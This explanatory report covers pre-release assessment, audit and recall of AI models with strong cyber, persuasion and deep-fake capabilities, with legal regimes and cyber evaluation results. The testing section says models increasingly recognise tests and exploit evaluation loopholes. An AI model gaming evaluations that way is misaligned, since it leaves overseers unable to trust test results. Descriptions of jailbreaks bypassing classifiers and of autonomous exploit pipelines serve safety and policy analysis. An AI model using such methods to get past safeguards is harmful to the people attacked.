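# Risk assessment before release, external audit and recall of AI models with strong cyber, persuasion or synthetic-media capabilities

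## The three capabilities and the steps of oversight

Oversight of advanced AI models consists of the tests, outside checks, reporting duties and legal powers that decide whether a powerful model reaches the public and whether it stays in use. Much of the concern behind it is about models that can break into computer systems, change people's minds at scale, or make convincing fake images, video and voices. Stopping a model already in use became a practical matter in June 2026, when the US government invoked export control, the body of law that requires a licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. The American developer Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling two of its models for every customer.

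### Three capabilities and the harm they can do

A model with strong cyber capability finds flaws in software and writes exploits, programs that use those flaws to break in. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an operation that Google's analysts believe was the first that AI ran from start to finish. When a developer patched a widely used program, a system the analysts named exploit_agent compared the code before and after the patch, inferred the flaw it fixed, drafted an exploit and ran it, with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. The analysts named no group or state, and based their view that the attackers spoke Russian on comments in the code.

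It is harder to say how much such tools add to the total number of attacks. Google counted 22 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of them) in August 2026, compared with 11 a month earlier in the year and an average of eight a month in 2025, but its count does not separate out AI's share. The number of exploits can also mislead. After PHP, a common web programming language, received two security patches in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most of them did not work.

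Specialists call cyber capabilities dual-use because defenders need the same skills as attackers. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reported that XBOW, a security company, took six days with the model to chain three bugs in the Chrome browser into an attack that ran code on Windows. Google has fixed all three bugs. Until the researchers told Google, their work was much the same as a criminal's, and nobody could have distinguished the two by testing the model's skill.

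Persuasive capability is the power to change what people believe or do, through conversation or text. For example, a campaign group could set up a friendly chatbot to win voters over on a tax question and hide who pays for it. Laboratory results suggest that it would persuade some of them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) tabulates a sample of experiments. In the largest of these, with 76,977 participants, AI shifted people's stated agreement on policy issues by 12 percentage points. In another, people wrote about social media with help from a slanted writing assistant. Their beliefs shifted by 13 points, and fewer than 30% noticed the slant.

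Beneficial persuasion can look almost identical to the harmful kind from outside. In an experiment with 2,190 people, researchers instructed a model to argue participants out of a conspiracy theory they believed in. Three turns of conversation cut that belief by 16.5 points, and the effect still held two months later. Bengio and colleagues define manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding and distinguish it from rational persuasion by honest argument, but they acknowledge that researchers disagree about where to draw the line. The laboratory figures also need some discounting, because there is still limited evidence that AI persuasion is widespread outside experiments or works better there than human writing. One likely reason is that distributing a message often costs more than writing it.

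Synthetic-media capability is the ability to make images, video or voices realistic enough to pass for recordings. For example, someone could copy a classmate's photographs from social media, use a model to turn them into a sexual image, and threaten to send it to the classmate's parents. Blackmail, non-consensual intimate images, scams and fraud are all documented misuses, though Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common they are. Labels do not help much, because many viewers still misjudge what they see and a sexual image of a real person can do harm even when everyone knows it is false. In one study, warnings raised viewers' accuracy at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%.

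Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, a deep fake is an AI-made or altered image, recording or video that resembles something real, such as a person, place or event, and that a viewer would wrongly take to be "authentic or truthful" (European Commission, *Article 3*). The definition does not depend on purpose. A studio that clones an actor's voice to dub them into another language uses the same function as a fraudster who clones a voice to ask a relative for money. The two cases differ in consent and disclosure, which are not properties of the model.

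### Models, systems and the people responsible for them

A model is a trained network, which consists of a very large set of numbers (its weights) and the code that runs them. A system is the product built around a model, including its interface, filters and tools.

Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows why the difference between a model and a system matters. Anthropic explained that the two shared one underlying model. Fable 5, for general use, came with a new set of classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. Blocked requests went to an older, less capable model instead. Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, came with the cyber safeguards lifted. Most people would call these two models, but strictly they are two systems built around one model, so a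 legal order has to specify whether it covers the model or a particular system.

Safeguards are the measures that stop people from misusing a capable model, such as trained refusals, classifiers, account checks and monitoring. Capability is what the model can do, and how well, under stated conditions. Evaluators therefore try to draw out the model's best performance when they measure capability, and try to get past the safeguards when they test those. In Anthropic's own tests, which involved no attempt to evade the safeguards, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks while its classifiers were on, but the model still had the skill. Anyone who finds a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, can use that skill. In a separate exercise, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security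 Institute made progress towards one in a brief session.

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so risk depends not only on a model's capability but also on who has the model, what they want and how well their targets can defend themselves. A model that writes excellent exploits but is available only to a few vetted security teams may pose less risk than a mediocre one that anybody can use. Assessors connect capability to risk through uplift, which is how much better or faster a person does a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had. If a search engine would have helped the attacker just as much, the uplift is close to zero, however impressive the model's answer looks.

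The term "systemic risk" is used in two senses. In the AI Act, whose sense is the one with legal consequences, it means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models (models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks). Bengio and colleagues use the term for harm that arises from changes in how people, organisations and societies behave as they adopt AI, such as disruption of the labour market.

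The Act also divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its professional activity. Suppose a developer sells access to its model to a software firm, which builds an assistant for sorting patients and sells it to a hospital. The developer is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system (a "downstream provider" in the Act's vocabulary), and the hospital is the deployer. A patient who tries a chatbot at home is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

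How users access a model largely determines what anyone can do about it later. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the provider or its cloud partner controls, and users send requests over the internet. The provider can monitor traffic, close accounts and change the safeguards for all users at once. For example, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned that were linked to malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

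An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A university can adapt it to a minority language, a clinic can keep its patients' data on site, and outside researchers can look for faults that the developer missed. A criminal can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can't cut off access by closing an account. Otto reported that the exploit_agent attackers combined frontier models (the most capable ones) with models that ran locally. Closing an account would therefore have taken away only some of the models they used.

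### From assessment to a decision to stop

Oversight roughly follows the life of a model. It starts with pre-deployment assessment, in which the provider tests the model and judges its risks before release. This includes release inside the company, since employees and automated agents can do damage with a model before customers have access to it.

The provider uses the results to decide whether to release the model and, usually, who gets access and on what terms. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected cyberdefenders and providers of critical software infrastructure. Two months later, it offered that level of capability to the general public, once it judged its new classifiers strong enough. A provider can also keep a model to itself or publish its weights.

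A provider that designs and runs the tests and earns money from the release has an interest in the outcome. In an external audit, an independent body with access to non-public information checks the provider's models, practices and claims. The audit can take place before release, when it may still affect the decision, or afterwards, when the auditors can also see whether the safeguards work as the provider described.

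Testing misses things and has become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues noted that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected until after release. Incident reporting is meant to catch what the tests missed. A serious incident is an event involving an AI model that the law requires its provider to report because of the harm it caused or risked. A report may lead only to a repaired filter, or it may lead the provider or a government to take the model out of use. Assessment then starts again, because whoever wants the model back in use has to show that the problem is gone.

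### Suspension, withdrawal and recall

Officials and companies use "suspension", "withdrawal" and "recall" loosely, but the terms have different meanings. A suspension is a stop, intended to be temporary, on access to a model or one of its functions. A withdrawal ends further supply of the model. A recall also returns or disables what users already have.

The AI Act defines two of the three, withdrawal and recall. Under Article 3(17), withdrawal is any measure that aims "to prevent an AI system in the supply chain being made available on the ...". Article 3(10) defines making available on the market as supply for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Under Article 3(16), recall is any measure that aims to return a system already "made available to deployers" to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. The Digital Omnibus,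 a package of amendments from 2026, changed other parts of Article 3 but not these two definitions, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* page shows.

Article 3 does not define suspension. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) provides the nearest EU equivalent, an urgent interim order that can keep a general-purpose model off the market before formal proceedings open.

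Both definitions cover "an AI system", but under the provision on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that providers of general-purpose models "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Of those measures, only restriction rests on a definition that mentions models, since Article 3(10) covers both systems and general-purpose models. The natural reading is that withdrawal and recall mean the same for a model as for a system, but the fit is imperfect because Article 3(16) concerns products in the hands of deployers, whereas a model often goes to downstream providers, who build it into their own systems. Recalling a model would also have wider effects, since it would disable every product that depends on it, whereas recalling the hospital's assistant would leave the underlying model running in other products.

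The vocabulary comes from physical goods, where a shop clears its shelves of a faulty kettle and owners send theirs back. A hosted model never leaves the provider's servers, so there is nothing to send. Take a provider that sells hosted access to a model that is good at analysing code:

- Suspension: after a report of a jailbreak, the provider turns off code analysis for all customers for two weeks while its engineers repair a classifier. Everything else keeps working, and customers keep their accounts.
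- Withdrawal: the provider accepts no new customers and takes the model off the cloud marketplaces where software firms choose one to build on. A bank that already uses the model carries on as before.
- Recall: the provider cancels every customer's access keys and shuts the service down. The next morning the bank's tool returns an error message.

The last two are hard to tell apart when the provider hosts the model. The provider's machines compute every answer afresh, so cutting off the bank could count as ending supply or as disabling something the bank already had. A suspension that covers all users also looks like a recall on its first day. They differ in whether the people who ordered the stop intend to lift it, and on what conditions. In June 2026 Anthropic objected that the government's evidence did not justify "recalling a commercial model". Anthropic later restored access, so the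 episode was a suspension in the sense used here.

None of these measures removes exploits, false images or other outputs that people have already saved. If the weights are open, the provider also cannot shut the model down. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take the files down, which partially withdraws the model and deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that motivated people can still find copies that others have stored or posted elsewhere. A full recall, in the sense of Article 3(16), would need the cooperation of everyone who has a copy.

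## Which models must be assessed before release, and who can require it

Stopping a model after release can come too late or miss some copies, so governments want the riskiest models tested before release. They can't require this of every model, since Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million, most of them small variants of other models. Each regime needs a rule for identifying the riskiest few, ideally one that a developer can apply before training starts.

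### Compute, company size and capability

The most common rule is based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate this number when they reserve the chips, and more compute has usually meant a more capable model. For most language models, a rule of thumb puts training compute at 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Each token takes about six operations per parameter: two to run it through the network (a multiplication and an addition) and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards.

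Take a model with 4×10^11 parameters (400 billion) and 1.5×10^13 training tokens (15 trillion):

6 × (4×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) = 3.6×10^25 operations

The result is 3.6 times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations and about a third of the 10^26 that California and New York use. The EU's strictest duties would therefore apply to this model, but the two state laws would not. The example is close to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, which Meta said took 3.8×10^25 operations to train. The developer would have to train a model of the same size on about 42 trillion tokens to cross the state threshold.

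The rule counts only the parameters used to process each token. Many recent models send each token through a small part of the network, a design called a mixture of experts. If the model above used only 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, training it on the same data would take 3.6×10^24 operations, and it would fall below the EU threshold too.

A compute threshold misses dangerous models that take little compute to train. Training methods improve, so a given skill takes less compute each year. Models also do better when they use more computation to answer, which happens after training and does not count towards any threshold. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one. The recitals of the EU AI Act count the computation used to generate such data, whereas the state definitions mention only the original training run and later modifications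 such as fine-tuning. Compute thresholds fit synthetic media worst, because a program that clones a voice from a few seconds of audio needs a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations.

A threshold based on company size spares small firms the cost of compliance, but it also leaves out a well-funded start-up with no sales yet, or a foreign laboratory that gives its model weights away. California's legislature acknowledged in the findings of SB 53, its law on frontier models, that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state might then need another law.

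Measured capability is the criterion for requiring assessment that comes closest to what people worry about. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader California bill in 2024, one objection was that it set strict standards by model size without enough regard to whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) recalled that veto and reported that OpenAI now wants Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" requirements. Under such a rule, however, a developer has to test a model to find out whether testing is required. The result also depends on how much effort the testers make, so a developer that makes less effort may escape the duty altogether.

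### The European Union's presumption

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have them once its training compute passes 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may disagree.

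The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers factors such as benchmark results, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and how many businesses use it. It can also change the threshold.

Article 55 then places four duties on the provider:

- to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
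- to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- to record and report serious incidents;
- to protect the model and its hardware against theft and intrusion.

Releasing the weights does not exempt a model from any of these obligations. The provider does not need anyone's approval to release a model, although the Commission can evaluate it under Article 92.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign, such as Meta, must show compliance some other way. Signatories must assess four risks for every model with systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence covers help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. Harmful manipulation covers strategically distorting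 the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

Synthetic media is not on that list. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, which could include mass-produced deep fakes, but the provider makes the first judgement about whether they qualify. The Act deals with deep fakes mainly through the labelling duties of Article 50, which apply whatever the size of the model.

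### California and New York

SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets thresholds for both training compute and company revenue. The law's text, as given in *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A large frontier developer is one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

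Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report by the time it releases a new model, with basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. Only large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes the capability thresholds the company uses, how it tests against them, what it does when a model crosses one, and how it uses outside assessors. A large developer must summarise the resulting risk assessments in its transparency report. The state does not set the tests or approve the results. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims.

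The law covers less than its thresholds suggest, because the framework has to address only "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. Cyberattacks are listed, but only those the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. A break-in that a criminal directs a model through therefore appears to fall outside that item, however large the damage. Persuasion and synthetic media are not listed. If a model cloned voices and defrauded people on its own initiative, that could count as theft by false pretence, but the losses from a single incident would have to exceed $1 billion.

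California handles fake media through other laws. Measures that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 ban the removal of digital watermarks and update the state's protection of people's likenesses, according to *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). These rules cover a model's output and how it is used, and none requires a developer to assess a model before release.

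New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter law. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It replaced the original article and left that ban out. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now copies California's two thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The remaining differences are mostly in administration:

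| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| State body | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and share the office's costs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
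| Review of definitions | Yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, starting by 1 January 2027 | Yearly report from 2028, which may recommend changes |

In New York, no large developer may operate a frontier model without a current registration statement on file. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not risk. The state opened registration in November 2026, and Attorney General Letitia James set up a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A proposed second version of the Act would require audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing power that companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

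The federal government has tried to stop such laws, so far with little effect on these two. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* listed the RAISE Act as a possible target. Six months later, states were regulating AI more, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

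Congress could override state AI laws, which an executive order probably cannot do. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would suspend state laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026), *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The draft targets laws aimed at the development of AI models, which closely describes SB 53 and RAISE. In exchange, large developers would have federal duties to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The dispute continued in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) described EPIC's campaign against every federal attempt to override state laws. Neither the courts nor Congress appear to have changed SB 53 or RAISE by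 then.

### Executive Order 14409

The federal government's scheme uses a single capability as its only criterion. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after withdrawing an earlier version over worries about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). An executive order instructs federal agencies, but it cannot put new duties on private companies unless a statute supports them.

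The full text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The purpose set out in Section 1 is to strengthen security by working with industry and without heavy regulation. Section 2, on defence, gives agencies 30 days for most of its tasks, including setting up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It also directs Homeland Security to help bodies such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, which may include the most capable models.

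Section 3, which covers release, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with it to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

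The 30-day period runs before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, although many accounts describe it as a review before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order does not define a trusted partner, limit how long partners may have exclusive access, or set terms for anyone else to get the model, so a covered model might never reach the public.

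Under section 3(c), none of this authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Section 5 includes the standard provision that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misclassified its model cannot rely on the order in court.

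A public benchmark would help attackers see which models are worth stealing or misusing, and developers could train models to do well or badly on it. But because the threshold is classified, outsiders can't check it, and a company planning a model can't calculate in advance which side it will fall on, as it can with a compute threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Persuasion and synthetic-media capabilities don't affect the designation.

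### The unpublished framework and GPT-5.6

Agencies finished the framework on time. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported on 3 August that a White House official had confirmed this without giving details. Constantin (2026) added in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had read the framework or when companies would start using it. By September a coalition from left and right was asking for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had seen the text, while open-source developers had largely been left out. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions …* that the unknowns included which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from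 sharing models with foreign governments.

The government was already testing models under older agreements. In 2024 the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these did not make the testing public or include every frontier company. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others did. Under the order, an intelligence agency decides which models count, and the Commerce Department is only consulted.

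OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 shows how the new arrangement worked in its first weeks. Before launch, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials, and said the government had asked for the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it bad news that the model was launching "in limited preview instead of the open access launch we were planning on". On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) collects these statements. Officials asked OpenAI to hold back the model before they had finished the framework for such requests.

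### Licensing in practice, or a voluntary scheme

Whether this amounts to licensing depends on what happens to a company that refuses. The order itself contains no penalty, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the government as inviting laboratories to take part without compelling them. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have gone further, because the order cites no statute that would support a permit scheme and the courts would quickly block one. Meta still had no agreement three weeks after the order, which is some evidence that a large company could hold out, at least for a while.

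Critics see the threat as coming from outside the order, in the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed it. Those controls took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that every other developer could see that the same might happen to it, so a request from officials now works like a command. In its view, the government in effect decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public may have it, all without a vote in Congress. It also worries that a president could abuse this power, for example by giving early access to only one political party.

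People on the right have made much the same argument. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, called the order an involuntary preapproval regime. Its main complaint was that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

The public evidence for the critics' view is two episodes in one month. In the second, OpenAI agreed to the government's request, so outsiders don't know what would have happened if it had refused. Still, any company planning a launch knows that the government has already forced a rival's model offline, and few boards would treat the government's next request as optional. The order creates no legal licensing requirement, but for a model with strong cyber skills it may have nearly the same effect in practice. The effect would be weaker for a model that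 is good at persuasion or faking voices, because the order gives officials no procedure for assessing one.

Large developers may not object to an assessment scheme. Just Security suggests that leading companies gain from one they help to design, because it makes them look trustworthy and makes it harder for competitors to enter the market. The Congressional Research Service raises the concern that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

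### Voluntary testing in the United Kingdom, mandatory filing in China

The UK also relies on developers' agreement. Its AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests models before release when developers give it access. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before launch, including on cyber tasks. No British law requires developers to submit models for testing or wait for the results. The institute's influence comes from its technical skill, which gives companies a reason to grant it access. It has no threshold for which models to test because it negotiates access to each one separately.

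China's legal requirement for assessment and filing depends on how a service is used, regardless of compute or revenue. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a provider must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The provider tests the service and submits the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which can ask for changes before the filing goes through. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing.

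The tests differ from Western ones as much as the threshold does. Under technical guidance from 2024, providers must draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank and show that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The forbidden content includes threats to state power, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. A model could pass these tests and still be very good at writing exploits.

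Unlike the EU code and the American laws, Chinese regulation has an explicit rule for synthetic media. The 2023 provisions on "deep synthesis" require a security assessment from anyone who supplies models or tools that generate or edit faces, voices and other biometric information. But China's generative AI measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so a company that keeps a model for its own use does not have to file it, however capable the model is. SB 53 and RAISE, by contrast, require large developers to assess the risks of internal use.

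## Testing a model's cyber capability

Laboratories and governments have more practice testing cyber capability than persuasion or synthetic-media capability. Assessors first describe the attack that worries people. They then choose tasks that resemble it, get the model to perform as well as it can, compare the results with what people and existing tools can do, and work out what they mean for real networks.

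### Stating the threat

A testable description of a threat includes an attacker, a target and a starting point. For example, the attacker might be a criminal with little training who has already got into a small company's network and wants to take over the rest of it. Assessors then know what kind of network to build and whom to compare the model with.

The threat also determines which flaws a test should cover. In the first months of 2026, Anthropic's researchers worked mostly on zero-days, which are flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about. However, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that much real-world harm comes from N-days, which are flaws that the vendor has disclosed but many users have not yet patched. Attackers can use the patch to find the flaw, as in the exploit_agent attack. A test that covers only zero-days would miss this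 threat.

Some threat statements require the developer to act unless it can rule out the threat. Ruling out a skill takes far more evidence than demonstrating it, because one success can show that a model has it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's safety framework defines that level roughly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

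### From quiz questions to whole networks

Cyber tests that more closely resemble a real attack cost more to build. The least realistic and least expensive are question sets. Evaluators ask the model hundreds of questions, and software marks the answers. This measures knowledge, such as whether the model recognises faulty code, but a high score does not show that the model can carry out an attack.

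In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model has to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, averaged over five runs with up to 50 million tokens each, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In results AISI published soon afterwards, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. The Decoder noted that the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview was within the margin of error. These puzzles mostly test one skill at a time, and the model can assume a solution exists.

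Searching real software for unknown flaws is a harder test, because nobody knows how many there are to find. Anthropic regularly runs its models against about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash each model can cause on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to full control over what the program does next. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* reported that across roughly 7,000 entry points in those projects, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the top step on ten fully patched targets. Ten out of 7,000 is a tiny success rate, but an attacker may need only one success.

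Anthropic reported in April 2026 that, outside that benchmark, Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human guidance. The company had not trained the model specifically for this. Its researchers attributed the skill to general improvements in reasoning about code and working independently, so a developer could produce a model with strong cyber capability while trying only to improve its programming.

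Finding a flaw and writing a working exploit for it are separate skills. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that when Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, its main concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, and succeeded twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partial control in 29 more cases. Mozilla had already patched all the flaws.

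Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench is a public test of the same skill. The model receives one of 41 recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and earns credit for each stage it completes on the way to a working exploit. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, used it to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave the model an overall score of 32%. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, at which an attacker can run any code they like, whereas the strongest models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws. The overall score alone can therefore suggest that a model completed some exploits when it completed none.

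The hardest tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model must cross from an initial foothold to a final target. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten.

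The April version had failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came before the industrial equipment, so the test had not measured its skill at attacking that equipment. A range can show that a model sustains a long operation and recovers from mistakes, but evaluators have to read the record of a failed run to find out what the model failed at.

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every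 time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

### Drawing out the best performance

A model's score depends heavily on how evaluators set it up, and getting its best performance is called elicitation. Evaluators give the model suitable tools, clear instructions, a large token budget and many tries. They also ask the developer to turn off safeguards, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. AISI and CAISI tested closed American models with safeguards off. They did not need to do this for Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

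Assessors can easily set the token budget too low. Models kept getting further through The Last Ones as AISI let them use more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to improve beyond that. In later work, AISI found that a higher limit changed the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that models could solve, and how fast the whole field seemed to be improving. An assessor who stops each run early to save money may therefore report that a model can't do something when it only ran out of tokens.

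Weak elicitation nearly always makes a model look safer than it is. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats test results as lower bounds, because a model that completes a task can do at least that much, while a failure may reflect a flaw in the test. An evaluator may have a few weeks before release, but thousands of users, including attackers, then have months to find better prompts and tools. Open-weight models may be underestimated most, because evaluators often run them in a set-up that nobody has tuned for them. The Decoder raised this caveat about AISI's comparison of open and closed models in July.

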